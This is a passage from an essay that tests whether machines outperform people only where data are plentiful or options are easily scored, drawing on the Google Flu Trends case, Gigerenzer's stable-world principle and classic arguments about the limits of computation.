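# Whether human skills can be reduced to computational advantages that machines can exploit

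## What the claim says and how to test it

Computers outperform people at some mental tasks but not at others, and researchers in psychology, computer science and economics have long disagreed about what distinguishes the two kinds of task. The claim examined here is that machines outperform people only at tasks with large data sets or many options, and that a significant share of human cognitive skills are not of this kind. Many people accept this claim, partly because it is simple.

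The claim has defenders in different fields. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* (2022) that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect few real-world tasks where AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues from economics that when a decision lacks the data it needs, someone has to choose credible assumptions, and that current machine learning is no better than people at choosing them.

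Two other camps reject the claim, one because they think it overestimates machines and the other because they think it overestimates people. In the first camp, van Rooij and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) that building a system with human-level cognition is computationally intractable. In the second, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI will probably outperform people by a wide margin in any endeavour, including those that call for creativity or social skill.

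### Algorithms, search and learning from data

An algorithm is a finite procedure whose every step a person or a machine can carry out mechanically. In long multiplication, for example, anyone who follows the steps gets the right answer, with or without a feel for numbers. A person can write an algorithm, or a machine can learn one from data. Skill that a person has but cannot state as rules is called tacit knowledge. Most of us can recognise a friend's face but cannot explain how. Tacit knowledge, which people often cite to defend a skill against the claim that machines could match it, stops a programmer who has to write the rules by hand but does not on its own stop a machine that learns from examples.

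Search means generating many possible answers or moves and keeping those that score best. A program for noughts and crosses can play every possible game to its end, record who wins, and pick a move after which the opponent cannot force a win. Search needs a scoring rule, a quick and reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. In noughts and crosses, the rule is three in a row. In software, it might be a unit test, which checks that a piece of code gives the expected output, and in mathematics, a proof checker.

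A program that learns from data, such as a spam filter, starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its makers feed it thousands of messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and after each wrong guess a fixed procedure adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been slightly less wrong. After enough adjustments the formula sorts new messages fairly well, though nobody wrote rules describing spam. It keeps working as long as new spam resembles the spam in its training messages. A situation with fixed rules, in which past data resemble future cases, is called a stable world. Email is only partly stable, since spammers change their wording once a filter starts to catch them. Many strong systems combine learning with search, including the best chess and Go programs, which use a learned formula to evaluate positions and search to look ahead.

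### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a machine could do a nurse's job, or a novelist's, may be asking any of these:

1. Does an algorithm for the skill exist?
2. Is it tractable, meaning that the time and memory it needs grow moderately, not explosively, with the size of the problem?
3. Can anyone find it, or can a machine learn it?
4. Would it do better than people?

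Showing that an algorithm could reproduce a human skill is almost trivial, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits (single yes-or-no signals) before one of them feels sure that the other has a mind. A table could list every possible history of such a conversation and, beside each, what the second person would say next. The table is finite, and looking up an entry in a finite table is an algorithm, even though this table would be nearly all gibberish and far too big for the observable universe. The same argument covers any skill whose inputs and outputs can be captured in a finite record. Whether such a table would *understand* anything is a separate, metaphysical question, and Aaronson fairly complains that opponents of AI tend to shift from one question to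 the other.

Nobody can build the lookup table, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2^n. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient, since it takes about n² steps, while the lookup table is inefficient. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. The convention is rough, since an algorithm that took n^10000 steps would count as efficient and be useless, but it matches practice surprisingly often. Perhaps no algorithm for imitating a person is much better than the table, in which case no computer could ever do it, even though an algorithm exists. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it if it were true. People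 who think the brain is an efficient computer already have a reason to think it false.

An efficient program might also exist but be too hard to find. Aaronson credits this possibility to the mathematician Gil Kalai. A computer could run the program easily, but finding it would take exponential resources, so no human being could ever write it. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns a difficulty of this kind, that of *learning* an algorithm from samples of situations and behaviour, but *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes whether proofs of that type can work. Evolution has already succeeded in one such search. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes it as a brute-force optimiser that took hundreds of millions of years to produce general abilities such as vision, and hundreds of thousands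 to produce the more specifically human ones.

The claim is about the last item on the list, whether a machine would do better, and the answer can be no even when the answers to the other three are yes. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best program can only draw. The task has no headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Guessing a fair coin has no headroom either, because even the best possible predictor is wrong half the time. The error that remains for such a predictor, because the outcome is partly random or unknowable, is called the irreducible error. Both tasks have algorithms that take a minute to write and run instantly, but using them gives a machine no advantage over people. So a machine's failure to beat people at a task does not show that the task is hard to reduce to computation, because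 the task may simply have no headroom.

### When "many options" means something

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 35^6, or 1.8 billion, possible lines of play over the next six half-moves (three by each side). A computer can go through them all, which no person can do. Most people have this kind of search in mind when they say that machines win at tasks with many options.

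Now take a sentence. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. A sentence of 20 tokens is then one of 50,000^20 possibilities, roughly 10^94. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms. A short apology to a neighbour thus offers incomparably more options than three moves of chess, and if options were all that mattered, computers should have mastered apologies first. (Whole games of chess are more numerous still, at least 10^120 by the usual estimate, but no program goes through those.)

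If we count this way, almost any task has many options. Chess is special because a program can *score* its options. Checkmate decides the game, and well before that, counting the pieces left on each side gives a rough but passable guide to who is winning. The apology has no such count. Its only real test is the neighbour's reaction, which comes late, happens only once, and depends on what sort of day the neighbour has had.

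Even with a scoring rule, a machine needs knowledge to steer its search towards promising candidates. Aaronson retells a point that the logician Kurt Gödel made in a 1956 letter. A computer could in principle find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols by generating all 2^n strings of symbols and checking each one. Each check is quick and completely reliable, but with n = 1000 the stars would burn out long before the computer finished. By one estimate a chess position offers only about three sensible moves, so a player who can spot them has 3^6 = 729 lines to look at instead of 1.8 billion. The number of options in a task therefore depends on who is doing it. Some researchers in marketing and behavioural economics think that shoppers also narrow their options, choosing from a private short list called a "consideration set", although *A Decision Theoretic Perspective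 on Artificial Superintelligence* notes that these researchers have not agreed on how such a list forms.

The claim has no content as worded, but a usable version is that machines outperform people only where they have a great deal of data from a stable world, or where they can generate options and score them easily and reliably. Some tasks clearly meet neither condition, so a machine that outperformed people at one of them would be strong evidence against this version.

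### What machines have that people lack

In *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders name four dimensions in which AI can have an advantage over people: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Speed matters for large jobs. A person can sharpen one blurry photograph but would take too long to sharpen every frame of a long video. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does well in one, as when software prices advertisements on web pages thousands of times a second. Scope is the range of tasks a system can do. A chatbot may write worse poems than a poet and worse code than a programmer, but no one person can match it across everything it does. Sophistication is the number of factors a system can weigh together. Their example is AlphaFold2, a model with 93 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that predicts how proteins fold.

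Consistency and copying also belong on the list. *Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) points to consistency: a machine weighs several factors by the same rule every time, while a person may weigh them differently from one occasion to the next. A machine's makers can also transfer what it learns to other machines, which lets them pool their experience in a way that human apprentices cannot.

Only some of these advantages bear on the claim. Speed helps with search, while sophistication and copying help a machine get more out of a large body of data. But a machine can have scale and scope while being worse than a competent person at every item. Schneier and Sanders write that the AI need not be more accurate than people, and that being "adequate and scalable" is often enough. That is an advantage in throughput, the amount of content that a person or machine produces in a given time. It may decide who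 keeps a job, but it does not show greater skill. Consistency is awkward for defenders of the claim, since it requires neither a lot of data nor a long list of options.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths traces much of what we admire in human thinking to our limited time, computation and communication.

Shortage of time means shortage of data. Whatever a person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model of 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths converts into over 5,000 years of non-stop speech. A creature with so little to go on needs a strong inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that make a learner favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. The reward is sample efficiency: it reaches a given level of skill after few examples.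 (Humans who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, Griffiths remarks, would not have survived.)

Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Computers have fully solved Rubik's cube, and a gigantic lookup table gives a solution of 20 moves or fewer from any position. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves and go through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first, but these methods are short enough to fit in a booklet. Finally, limited communication explains language, teaching and scientific journals, which all work around our inability to copy the contents of one brain into another.

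If Griffiths is right, his account explains why machines should pull ahead where data and computation are plentiful: they don't face the human limits on either. It gives less support to the part of the claim about human skills. On this account, people learn from a handful of examples because they cannot get more, and a machine that can get more doesn't need to learn that way. Griffiths does expect a distinctively human flavour of intelligence to survive, but that doesn't settle who gets the better results. Any lasting human edge should be found where machines face the same shortages. He suggests sciences with very little data, such as cosmology, software that must adapt quickly to a new user, and space probes with little power and a slow link to Earth.

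### What would count against the claim, and for it

The clearest counterexample would be a machine that beats skilled people with little data and few options. One possible example, cited in *Hybrid Intelligence*, is the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 finding that very simple statistical formulas predicted better than human experts. A defender can reasonably reply that the formulas dealt with similar cases repeatedly in a fairly stable world, but would then be giving up the "large data sets" half of the claim and relying on stability.

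Stability needs a separate test of whether machines still outperform trained people when the rules shift or the past misleads. To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor named their test cases in advance. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

It is also unclear what counts as "little data", since a language model may pick up a new task from three examples, but only after training on a vast amount of text. If that text counts, hardly any modern system could ever refute the claim, and if it doesn't, refutations are easy to find. People have prior training of a sort too, because, as Griffiths points out, one can regard evolution as training that took place before birth. A fair comparison has to report both the examples of the task and all the training that came before them.

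The claim would be supported if machines still failed to surpass people at a task with neither stable data nor a scoring rule, even though developers with ample money and computing power had worked on it for years and human performance left room for improvement. The support would be stronger if a machine's lead at some other task also shrank whenever its data went stale or someone removed its scoring rule. A list of AI's current failures is much weaker evidence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers such a list, which includes common sense, mental flexibility and monitoring one's own performance. One of its examples is a programming agent, Claude Code, that persisted with a bad strategy, and the paper concedes that a later release may fix that case.

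Lists of skills that machines lack have tended to shrink. People once took chess, translation and fluent conversation as sure signs of intelligence, and changed their minds when computers managed them. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* allows that each revision may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) is more critical of giving human thought a special status whatever machines achieve, and warns of a "god of the gaps". The claim can be abused in a similar but subtler way. Nearly every task has many options if they are counted a certain way, so after a machine wins, a defender can always say the task was the kind that suits machines. The only protection is to classify the task before anyone looks at the result, by how much data there is, how stable the task's conditions are, and whether there is an easy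 and reliable way to score answers.

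## The case that machines win only with much data or many options in a stable world

Gigerenzer's version of the claim rests on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the ball must land in one of 37 pockets, each with a probability of 1 in 37. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes or their consequences in advance. His examples of uncertainty are hiring an employee, forecasting an election and predicting flu infections. They come from a passage in his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that the blogger performativebafflement quotes in a hostile review.

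He derives what he calls the stable-world principle from this distinction. It holds that complex algorithms do best when conditions are stable and data are plentiful. In an extract from the book, published in Behavioral Scientist, he adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. The principle thus makes a claim about machines and a claim about people, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

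Stability also explains why "large data sets" and "many options" belong in the same claim. Where the rules are fixed, a program can generate its own data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, given little more than a description of the game and a lot of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrast this with applications where errors have serious consequences and nobody can easily simulate the task, such as self-driving cars, which took over two decades to improve through a similar process. In its strongest form, the claim is that machines win where experience is easy to get and stays valid.

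### Why a complex model can lose to a simple rule

The statistical argument for the principle starts by splitting a model's error into parts. Imagine fitting the same model many times, each time to a different sample of past cases. The model's bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how widely its predictions scatter around their own average from one sample to the next. For squared errors,

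expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible error.

Adding adjustable numbers to a model usually lowers its bias, because the model can fit more complicated patterns. It also tends to raise the variance, because the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting.

Complex models need a lot of data to keep their variance low. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its expected squared error is 9, excluding irreducible error. A complex model has a bias of 1 and, when fitted to a small sample, a variance of 12, so its error is 13, which is worse than the rule's. Ten times as much data would typically cut the model's variance to about 1.2 and its error to about 2.2, far below the rule's.

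More data help only if they describe the conditions in which the prediction will be tested. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021) compares a model fitted to the past with a rule that repeats the last observation, in a world where the average suddenly jumps. In a simple example, each week's value is a fixed average plus random noise with variance σ². In a stable world, a model that has learned the average has an expected squared error of σ². Repeating last week's value doubles that error to 2σ², because last week's noise affects the prediction and this week's noise affects the outcome.

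If the average jumps unexpectedly by an amount d, the fitted model's squared error is d² + σ² every week until someone refits it. The rule makes the same large error once, then its squared error returns to 2σ². From the second week on, the rule is more accurate whenever the jump is bigger than the typical size of the noise. If flu normally accounts for 2% of doctor visits, give or take 0.3 points, and an epidemic raises the average to 5%, the fitted model's weekly squared error rises from 0.09 to 9.09, while the rule's returns to 0.18.

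### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example is a real contest of this kind. In the United States, nearly 3,000 healthcare providers report every week what share of their outpatients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the national figure on the Friday after the week ends. Google thought it could estimate this figure sooner, because people with flu tend to search for their symptoms.

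Google's engineers counted how often Americans made each of 50 million common searches, week by week from 2003. They tried 450 million models and settled on 45 queries whose popularity had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. A linear formula then turned the share of searches that were flu-related into an estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. On the 2007–08 season, which they had held back for testing, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. Google launched the service, Google Flu Trends, in November 2008.

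Swine flu arrived the following spring. According to Gigerenzer, the model failed because it had learned to expect flu in winter and little of it in summer. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by staff of Google and the CDC, gives a more detailed account. It found that the correlation fell to 0.29 during the first wave, from March to August 2009. Over the whole pandemic, the model's estimates were on average 1.4 percentage points too low, more than five times its average error in the six earlier seasons. Almost half of the searches it relied on were about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of those searches in 2009. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the disease well, but the model gave them little weight.

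In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, most of them about flu symptoms, and fitted it to data that included the first wave. The new model did well for the rest of the pandemic, but between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. One suspected reason is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

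Gigerenzer and three colleagues then tested a very simple rule, the recency heuristic. (A heuristic is a rule that uses little information and ignores the rest.) It predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent figure from the CDC. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), they applied it to every week for which Flu Trends had made a prediction, from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. Predicting zero flu-related visits every week would have given an error of 1.8 points.

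The CDC revises its figures as late reports come in, and the main comparison used the final versions, which aren't available when a prediction is made. On the figures as first released, the rule still had a lower error than Flu Trends, 0.27 compared with 0.42. A linear regression with two fitted numbers had a slightly lower error than the rule on those figures, at 0.24.

The rule uses more information than "one data point" suggests, though. That number summarizes reports from thousands of clinics, collected through an expensive public system, and it only becomes available on the Friday of the week it is used to predict. Google wanted an estimate without having to wait for the clinics' reports. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, stress that Google's developers proposed the tool as a supplement to the CDC's system, and think that critics have judged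 it against goals it was never meant to meet.

### Simplicity or adaptability

In the flu contest, one complex method lost to one simple rule. Castle accepts the result but thinks the study draws the wrong lesson from it. In her view, the rule won because it adapts at once when the average shifts, which has little to do with simplicity. Always forecasting the long-run average is about as simple as a forecast can be, and it would have failed in 2009 as badly as Google's forecast did. The study also tested repeating the figure from the same point in the previous year, which is just as simple as repeating last week's, and this gave an error of 0.73. Castle also warns that the recency rule cannot forecast an epidemic during exponential growth, because the rule is always a week behind.

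If she is right, a complex model that keeps adapting should beat the recency rule, and the one Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) describe in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* does. It combines past flu levels with search data and is refitted every week to the preceding two years. It starts with about 100 search terms, and a penalty on complexity removes most of them, leaving 14 in an average week. Their tests used the same recency rule as the baseline, calling it the "naive method", so the figures are easy to compare.

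| Method | What it uses | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict zero every week | Nothing | 1.8 |
| Repeat last year's figure | One CDC figure | 0.73 |
| Google Flu Trends | Search data | 0.38 |
| Repeat last week's figure | One CDC figure | 0.20 |
| ARGO | Two years of search data and CDC figures | About 0.13 |

The first four rows cover March 2007 to August 2015. The last covers March 2009 to July 2015, when the recency rule's error was also 0.20 and ARGO's was 35% lower. During the swine flu outbreak, when the rule should do best under the stable-world principle, ARGO's error was 42% lower than the rule's. ARGO's estimate was too low in the first week, but the model corrected this in the second by shifting weight from past flu levels to search terms.

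This test was retrospective, and its designers had the advantage of knowing how Flu Trends had failed, but they did check that ARGO still won when it had only the CDC figures available at the time. Kandula and Shaman got a compatible result with a different method. They fed Google's published estimates and the CDC's recent figures into a standard machine-learning model, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first releases. In the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 5.75 to 0.62.

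Some evidence favours Gigerenzer. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015) tested a flexible model that used search data alone, with no recent CDC figures to correct it. Its average error was about 10% of the true value or slightly less in the 2008–09, 2010–11 and 2011–12 seasons. In the pandemic season of 2009–10 it was nearly 15%, no better than Flu Trends. Search data became a worse guide when conditions changed, and the models that performed best under those conditions also used a recent official figure.

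Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) concede much to their critics in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. They now say that researchers should map which situations favour simple models and which favour complex ones, rather than ask which kind is more accurate in general, and they accept hybrids of the two. But they reject Castle's argument that modellers can control overfitting by keeping only predictors that pass an extremely strict statistical test. With 10,000 candidates and a threshold of 0.0001, Castle had argued, only about one irrelevant predictor would survive on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that Google had already cut 50 million search terms to 45 and failed anyway, because no amount of pruning prepares a model for a shock that is absent from its data. That seems right, but it applies to any forecaster who learns from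 past data and then stops learning from new data.

### Who won the flu contest

No human forecaster took part. Both methods were procedures that a computer can run, and the winner needs one line of code. The result is therefore evidence against a certain kind of complex model, but it doesn't show whether people or machines forecast better. Gigerenzer would probably accept that a computer can run the rule, since he presents it as a success for "psychological AI", the idea of making computers smarter by copying how people decide, which he and his colleagues trace to Herbert Simon. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, a summary of his research, calls for combining such heuristics with machine learning. But if people judge well under uncertainty because they use a set of short rules, and the rules still work when a machine follows them, then this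 part of human judgement is unusually easy to automate.

He can still argue that people found the rules, sometimes without help from science. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they counted customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. Applied to thousands of customers, this rule misclassified 23% at the airline and 17% at the clothing company, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online CD shop, the two methods did equally well. The managers deserve credit for a good rule, but a computer can apply it to the customer list as well as they can.

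A better defence is that the human skill lies in knowing which rule suits which situation, such as when a forecaster should discard ten years of data and trust last week's. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe this as a choice made at a level above any single model, and they don't claim to have a complete theory of it. Yet ARGO made a small choice of this kind in May 2009, when it shifted its weights in response to a change in the flu without human intervention. The flu case can't settle the much harder question of whether machines can make such choices across open-ended problems, where someone first has to work out which data are relevant.

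The flu study cites a finding that fits poorly with the principle's claim about people. William Sherden, in a 1998 book on the prediction business, concluded that economists' forecasts beat simple rules for very stable quantities such as government spending but lost to them for volatile ones such as interest rates. The economists may have relied too much on complex models, but having brains that evolved for uncertainty did not give them an advantage over simple rules where uncertainty was greatest.

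### From flu to language models

Flu Trends is also a poor proxy for the systems people now argue about. It was a linear formula from 2008 that counted searches and could not distinguish searches by sick people from searches by curious ones. It also could not take in news that a new virus was spreading. A language model can read that news the day it appears, but it may still forecast poorly.

Gigerenzer anticipated this objection. He writes that the success or failure of one Google algorithm is not his point, because the principle applies to every algorithm that uses the past to predict an indeterminable future. Stated that broadly, the principle also applies to people, who have only the past to go on, whether they got it from experience, reading or evolution. To show that it favours people, Gigerenzer would have to identify something they do with the past that no algorithm could do, and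 the flu study offers only a rule that an algorithm did follow.

He has recently extended the principle to chatbots. In *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors*, an interview with LMU Munich, he calls ChatGPT "a statistical machine". The notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quote him as saying that "large language models work by correlations between words; that's not understanding", and that AI falters under uncertainty. They give chess and translation as areas where it works. He regards talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing, and believes that the instability of the world holds back progress more than any shortage of computing power.

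A task can present new cases every time and still count as stable if we describe it at the right level. Nearly every sentence a translator receives is new, and the rules of a language are much less fixed than those of chess, but a language changes slowly enough for a model to learn it from old texts. Similarly, the number of flu patients fluctuated, but ARGO's method for updating its estimate did not need to change. Because stability depends on how we describe the task, the principle is hard to apply in advance. We cannot say whether negotiating or comforting a friend belongs to a stable world until we know whether it has lasting regularities and whether a machine can find them, which is more or less the question the principle was supposed to answer.

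Gigerenzer's book lists job applications, bail decisions, cancer treatment and social work as areas where theory, data or stability is lacking, and it concludes that the power of AI there is often a mirage. The blogger performativebafflement raises a different objection, that an algorithm with many faults may still beat a tired person reading ten thousand applications or a judge going by gut feeling. This is the right comparison to make, and psychologists have compared simple formulas with experts since Meehl in the 1950s. But the blogger gives no evidence for the claim that algorithms are between 10 and 10,000 times better at these tasks, and overlooks that Gigerenzer usually recommends an explicit rule rather than gut feeling. The review is more convincing when it points out that a book published in 2022 could not take account of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released a year later.

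### Narayanan and Kapoor: close to the limit already

Narayanan and Kapoor define the human competitor much more carefully. They argue that machines easily beat people at chess because people are slow. The gap is so wide that a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. Most other jobs don't require long chains of rapid calculation or split-second reactions. When one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole.

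For many of the remaining tasks, where speed matters little, Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument. They think that the irreducible error is high and that people are already close to it, so a machine has almost no room to do better. Even with unlimited data, it might only match a good human team.

They predict from this reasoning that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They add that the forecasting prediction holds particularly for teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools.

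The prediction concerns only persuading people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss earlier experiments in which language models tried to persuade volunteers. In some tests, the volunteers only had to say whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but the essay notes that people often give to charity voluntarily. By this standard, even a chatbot that is very good at changing opinions or raising donations has not refuted the prediction.

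Researchers have since run forecasting tournaments and persuasion experiments that bear on both predictions, but the reasoning behind the predictions also has gaps. Speed is only one human limit. People also forget, get tired, read a tiny fraction of what is relevant, and weigh the same facts differently on different days. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they consider making an allowance for "well-known but minor" weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting, but they don't say how large it should be. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) If a machine beat the best forecasters only through better calibration, anyone who had to act on the forecasts would surely count that as a defeat for the humans, but it isn't clear whether Narayanan and Kapoor would.

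The essay also doesn't measure how close people are to the limit. This is easy to misjudge, because a method's lead over its rivals is little evidence of how close it is to the best possible method. In 2014, a rule with an error of 0.20 points was beating Google's flu estimates, and a regression on the same data did no better than the rule. Someone looking at those figures might well have decided that the remaining error was noise. A year later, ARGO removed about a third of it.

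Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. That may be a sensible way to think about power in society, but it would mean people could never lose a contest against AI, since a team with the best machine can always copy its answers. Their prediction about forecasting is testable only because it limits people to *simple* tools.

Gigerenzer, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects machines to fall short of expectations in an uncertain world, but they disagree about how well people will do by comparison. If human intelligence is specially suited to uncertainty, as Gigerenzer holds, trained forecasters should beat machines at predicting elections and wars. If people and machines face the same irreducible error, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, they should do about equally well. A tie would therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor and count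 against Gigerenzer, while a clear and lasting win for the machines would count against all three.

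## The case that some human skills cannot be computed or learned

Gigerenzer, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines will do much better than people in an unstable world, but their arguments would hold even if every human skill could be computed. Other writers argue that certain skills are not algorithms, and still others that no machine could feasibly learn human-like skill from data. If either group is right, machines could not match some human skills however much data and computing power anyone collects.

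Almost any skill has an algorithm of a sort, Aaronson's lookup table, so calling a skill "not an algorithm" must mean either that people do not exercise it by following one, or that no algorithm anyone could build would get equally good results. How people do a task does not determine whether they do it better than machines, since chess programs beat grandmasters without thinking like them.

### Dreyfus on skill without rules

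In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for a machine to reason from. He argued that skilled people don't work like that. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the road and often cannot state any rule that would produce the same driving.

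Rules also need interpreting. "Slow down when the road is dangerous" helps only someone who can tell which of the countless things in view bear on danger, and a further rule for picking those out would itself need interpreting. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this endless regress because they already have a feel for the situation, which comes from having a body, a childhood and a culture. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) summarizes the argument that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have none of these.

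AI researchers had met a version of this difficulty. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of how a program can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces how philosophers then widened it into a problem about relevance. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it stands outside the room listing the thousands of things it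 should ignore.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, replied that Dreyfus should have called his book "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do". The regress of rules is a problem only if someone has to write the rules, and a machine that learns from examples doesn't need written rules.

Fjelland thinks that chatbots still have the weaknesses Dreyfus described. One of his examples is the pause in conversation, whose right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just glanced at a phone. A rule covering all of this would be impractical to write. But people also time their pauses without a rule, and recordings of conversations contain millions of examples to learn from. Experiments would have to show whether a machine can learn enough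 from them. Dreyfus described how people acquire skills, and his conclusion follows only if there is no other way to acquire them.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, tried to prove that mathematicians can do something no machine can. Their argument starts from a theorem that Gödel published in 1931, and in outline it runs like this:

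1. A machine that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Call the system F.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and covers basic arithmetic, then there is an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". Gödel showed that F cannot prove G, which makes G true.
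3. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot. Since F could be any machine, no machine is the equal of a mathematician.

The usual reply is that mathematicians can see that G is true only if they know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. We can be confident that a simple system is consistent, but the argument requires F to match everything a human mathematician could ever prove, and nobody has seen the axioms of such a system, let alone checked them. Mathematicians also sometimes believe contradictory things. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

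Alan Turing answered an argument of this kind in 1948. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes his reply that it "rests essentially on the condition that the machine must not make errors", which intelligence does not require. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that a machine that takes some steps at random, and is right only with a certain probability, is subject to the same incompleteness results as one that is always right. That is true, but it shows only that fallible machines have limits. Lucas and Penrose's argument also requires people to be free of those limits, which nobody has shown.

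Unlike Dreyfus, Lucas and Penrose make a claim about results, since they name an output that a person can supply and the machine cannot. This output, the sentence G, is unusual because it is constructed from a description of one particular machine. An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, and the new machine would prove it in one line, though it would have an unprovable sentence of its own. The argument gives no reason to expect machines to fail at the theorems mathematicians work on, and machines now prove some that people had tried and failed to prove.

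### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Saba (2022), reviewing the first edition of their book, thought theirs was perhaps the strongest argument ever made against it. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core of the argument. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer could reproduce human intelligence only with an adequate model of the system that generates it. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this system, a human body in its natural and social surroundings, is a complex system, and that nobody can build adequate models of complex systems. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine can at best emulate a mind partially, as a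 forecast emulates the weather.

In their definition, a complex system has parts and boundaries that change over time, and the parts are of different kinds that interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its exchanges with its surroundings keep changing. It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic.

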